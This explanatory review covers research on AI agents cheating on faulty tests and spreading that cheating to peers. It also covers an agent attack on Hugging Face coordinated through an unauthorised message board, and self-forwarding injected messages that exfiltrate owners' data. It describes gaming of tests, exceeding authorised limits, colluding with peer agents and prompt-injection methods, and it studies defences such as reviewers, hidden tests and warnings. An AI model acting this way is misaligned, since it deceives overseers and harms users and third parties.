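Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents convert to reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The 17 preregistered experiments used six frontier models, five of them from OpenAI, and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

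Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore submitted a program that failed the test, or reported the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for only that input.

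When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of every member's previous submission, with each submission labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated.

The statement in the team instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests caused the cheating, not the team itself. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and read this statement, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not see it.

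Once the record contained accepted cheats, 94% of the agents that saw one cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone can't prove that agents copied the cheats they saw, because some problems may be easier to cheat on than others. Teams working on those problems would have more cheats in their records and more new cheating even if nobody copied.

Vaid therefore planted records and compared identical agents on the same problems. The table shows the share that cheated.

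| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The conditions differed only in the record, so this is good evidence that seeing an accepted cheat causes cheating. Most of the effect came from the first cheat, so these agents did not need to see several. But every task had a faulty test that no program could pass without cheating, so the experiments do not show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work. They also do not show whether agents copy other kinds of violation as readily.

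The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues tested older models with a different cheat and found nearly the opposite ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1%. But with ten examples, GPT-5.5 adopted the cheat in 25% of the cases where its first program failed and it could try again.

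### Why rejection is not enough

In another set of experiments, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Nearly all of them copied it when it was labelled "accepted", and most did even when it was labelled "rejected". When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

An AI reviewer that read each submission did better, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the next agent saw the cheat in the record along with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated anyway.

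A visible cheat can influence other agents by suggesting that the group permits cheating and by providing working code. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the code. Vaid finds evidence for both influences. The labels had a strong effect, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, which suggests that permission matters. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the code matters too, since no honest program could pass.

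If six agents each read a rejected cheat and 34% of them cheat as a result, R is about 2, so cheating could still grow. This estimate is rough because some of the 34% might have cheated without seeing it, and the reviewer experiment didn't measure any further spread.

A reviewer can do more if rejected programs never reach the other agents. The formula from Hu and colleagues then multiplies R by the share of cheats the reviewer passes, divided by the share of honest solutions it passes. If R is 2 and the reviewer passes 10% of cheats and 80% of honest solutions, R falls to 0.25.

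In their tests, every separate reviewer reduced the number of cheats in the delivered programs, several to zero or nearly zero. But even the strictest reviewers rejected some honest solutions, and most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that a program had passed the tests. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

### New problems and large networks

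Agents that have seen a cheat may also cheat on a different problem. In one experiment, agents solved a first problem with an accepted cheat in view, then a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. On the second problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the earlier conversation, which the fresh agent could not see.

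Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous submissions of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first of two problems rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, growing by an average of about 40% per round.

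The planted cheater did not start most of this cheating. Only its six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 free agents, could see its code, so at least 8% of the rest must also have cheated in the first round. A separate experiment suggests why these agents cheated. In it, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest programs fail, compared with none when the record was empty, so honest members can encourage cheating just by showing that honest work doesn't pass.

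None of the 3,055 submissions on the second problem was a cheat, although these networks also contained a planted cheater. The evidence that cheating spreads through networks therefore comes from one problem. The 2% figure probably also includes agents working on the second problem, which would make the contrast with 44% look larger than it was on the first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and each agent was meant to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, as in Vaid's experiments.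 About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% of agents on the board after one agent confirmed a breakthrough. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents joined because they expected the attack to help the board's wider effort to cheat on the test, and because they tended to help their "peers". Some agents recruited others and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Nine of 30 sampled agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

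This looks like conversion, but the incident had no control group. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, quotes an agent that justified continuing with "peers doing it". Anderson also points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. The breakthrough also made the attack more useful, and copies of the same model may react the same way to the same news without pressuring one another.

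The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. About 5% of the agents involved ran on this model, and the investigators could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

Training may have made the agents easier to recruit. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under another agent's direction was an important factor. The investigators heard a similar explanation from one researcher but did not test it.

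Wu and colleagues tested a related weakness under controlled conditions. In 20 scenarios, agents on four model services took a harmful action in 0% to 5% of ordinary tasks. When they inherited another agent's unfinished harmful work and were told to continue, they took the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when they received the harmful request directly. The inherited work came from a model modified to refuse less. The test covered only one handover, so it doesn't measure how far harmful work would spread.

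### Messages that ask agents to pass them on

A message can also include instructions to spread it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. In one test, a message contained instructions for an agent to send back its owner's private data and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

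Each agent forwarded this message to just one other, so R could not exceed 1. The message lasted because every agent complied. If one agent in ten had refused, the message would have reached about nine agents on average before stopping. A message that told agents to forward it to two others could have kept spreading even if almost half of them refused.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied such messages more systematically. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite texts that promoted an idea or an action, and kept the versions that spread best. In one setting, six agents worked together on software. In another, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation after each meeting, so a text could survive only in their files.

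Agents that copied the text into the file containing their own standing instructions passed it on in 55% of later meetings, compared with 17% for agents that stored it elsewhere. At those rates, R exceeds 1 if an agent meets at least two others after storing the text in its instructions, or at least six after storing it elsewhere.

Harmful texts spread less than harmless ones, and some models resisted almost completely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the action texts even when they were in its own instructions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a simulated social network, where other posts diluted the message, the same method failed to produce a text that spread well.

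Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped almost all transmission. The warning still worked against new texts that the researchers developed specifically to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its instructions. Such warnings can therefore lower R in two ways, by preventing adoption and by helping infected agents recover.

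### Warnings before and after acceptance

Warnings were less reliable against the copied cheats. When the record had no labels, 20% of agents still cheated after a message in the team chat identified the faulty test and the rule. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated after the same message. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, the rate of cheating on the first problem after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

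The two kinds of warning had to stop different things. A self-spreading text contains an unusual instruction, such as to change one's own instructions, so an agent can recognise it from a general description. Following it also does little for the agent's assigned task. An accepted cheat looks like ordinary code and passes on a problem where no honest solution does. The agents that copied it already had instructions not to cheat, so a general warning like the one that stopped the self-spreading texts might have added little.

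This suggests acting before a cheat gains approval. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Fixing impossible tasks should also help, since both the experiments and the Hugging Face incident involved agents that could not succeed honestly. Even without a fix, a note saying the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna.

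Vaid's warnings were all true, but a corrupted member could send false ones. In another test by Microsoft Research, an attacker got one agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. In response, 42 agents posted 299 comments, and some of these agents invented supporting evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. A group that acts on every warning may stop cheats from spreading but become easier to turn against its honest members.
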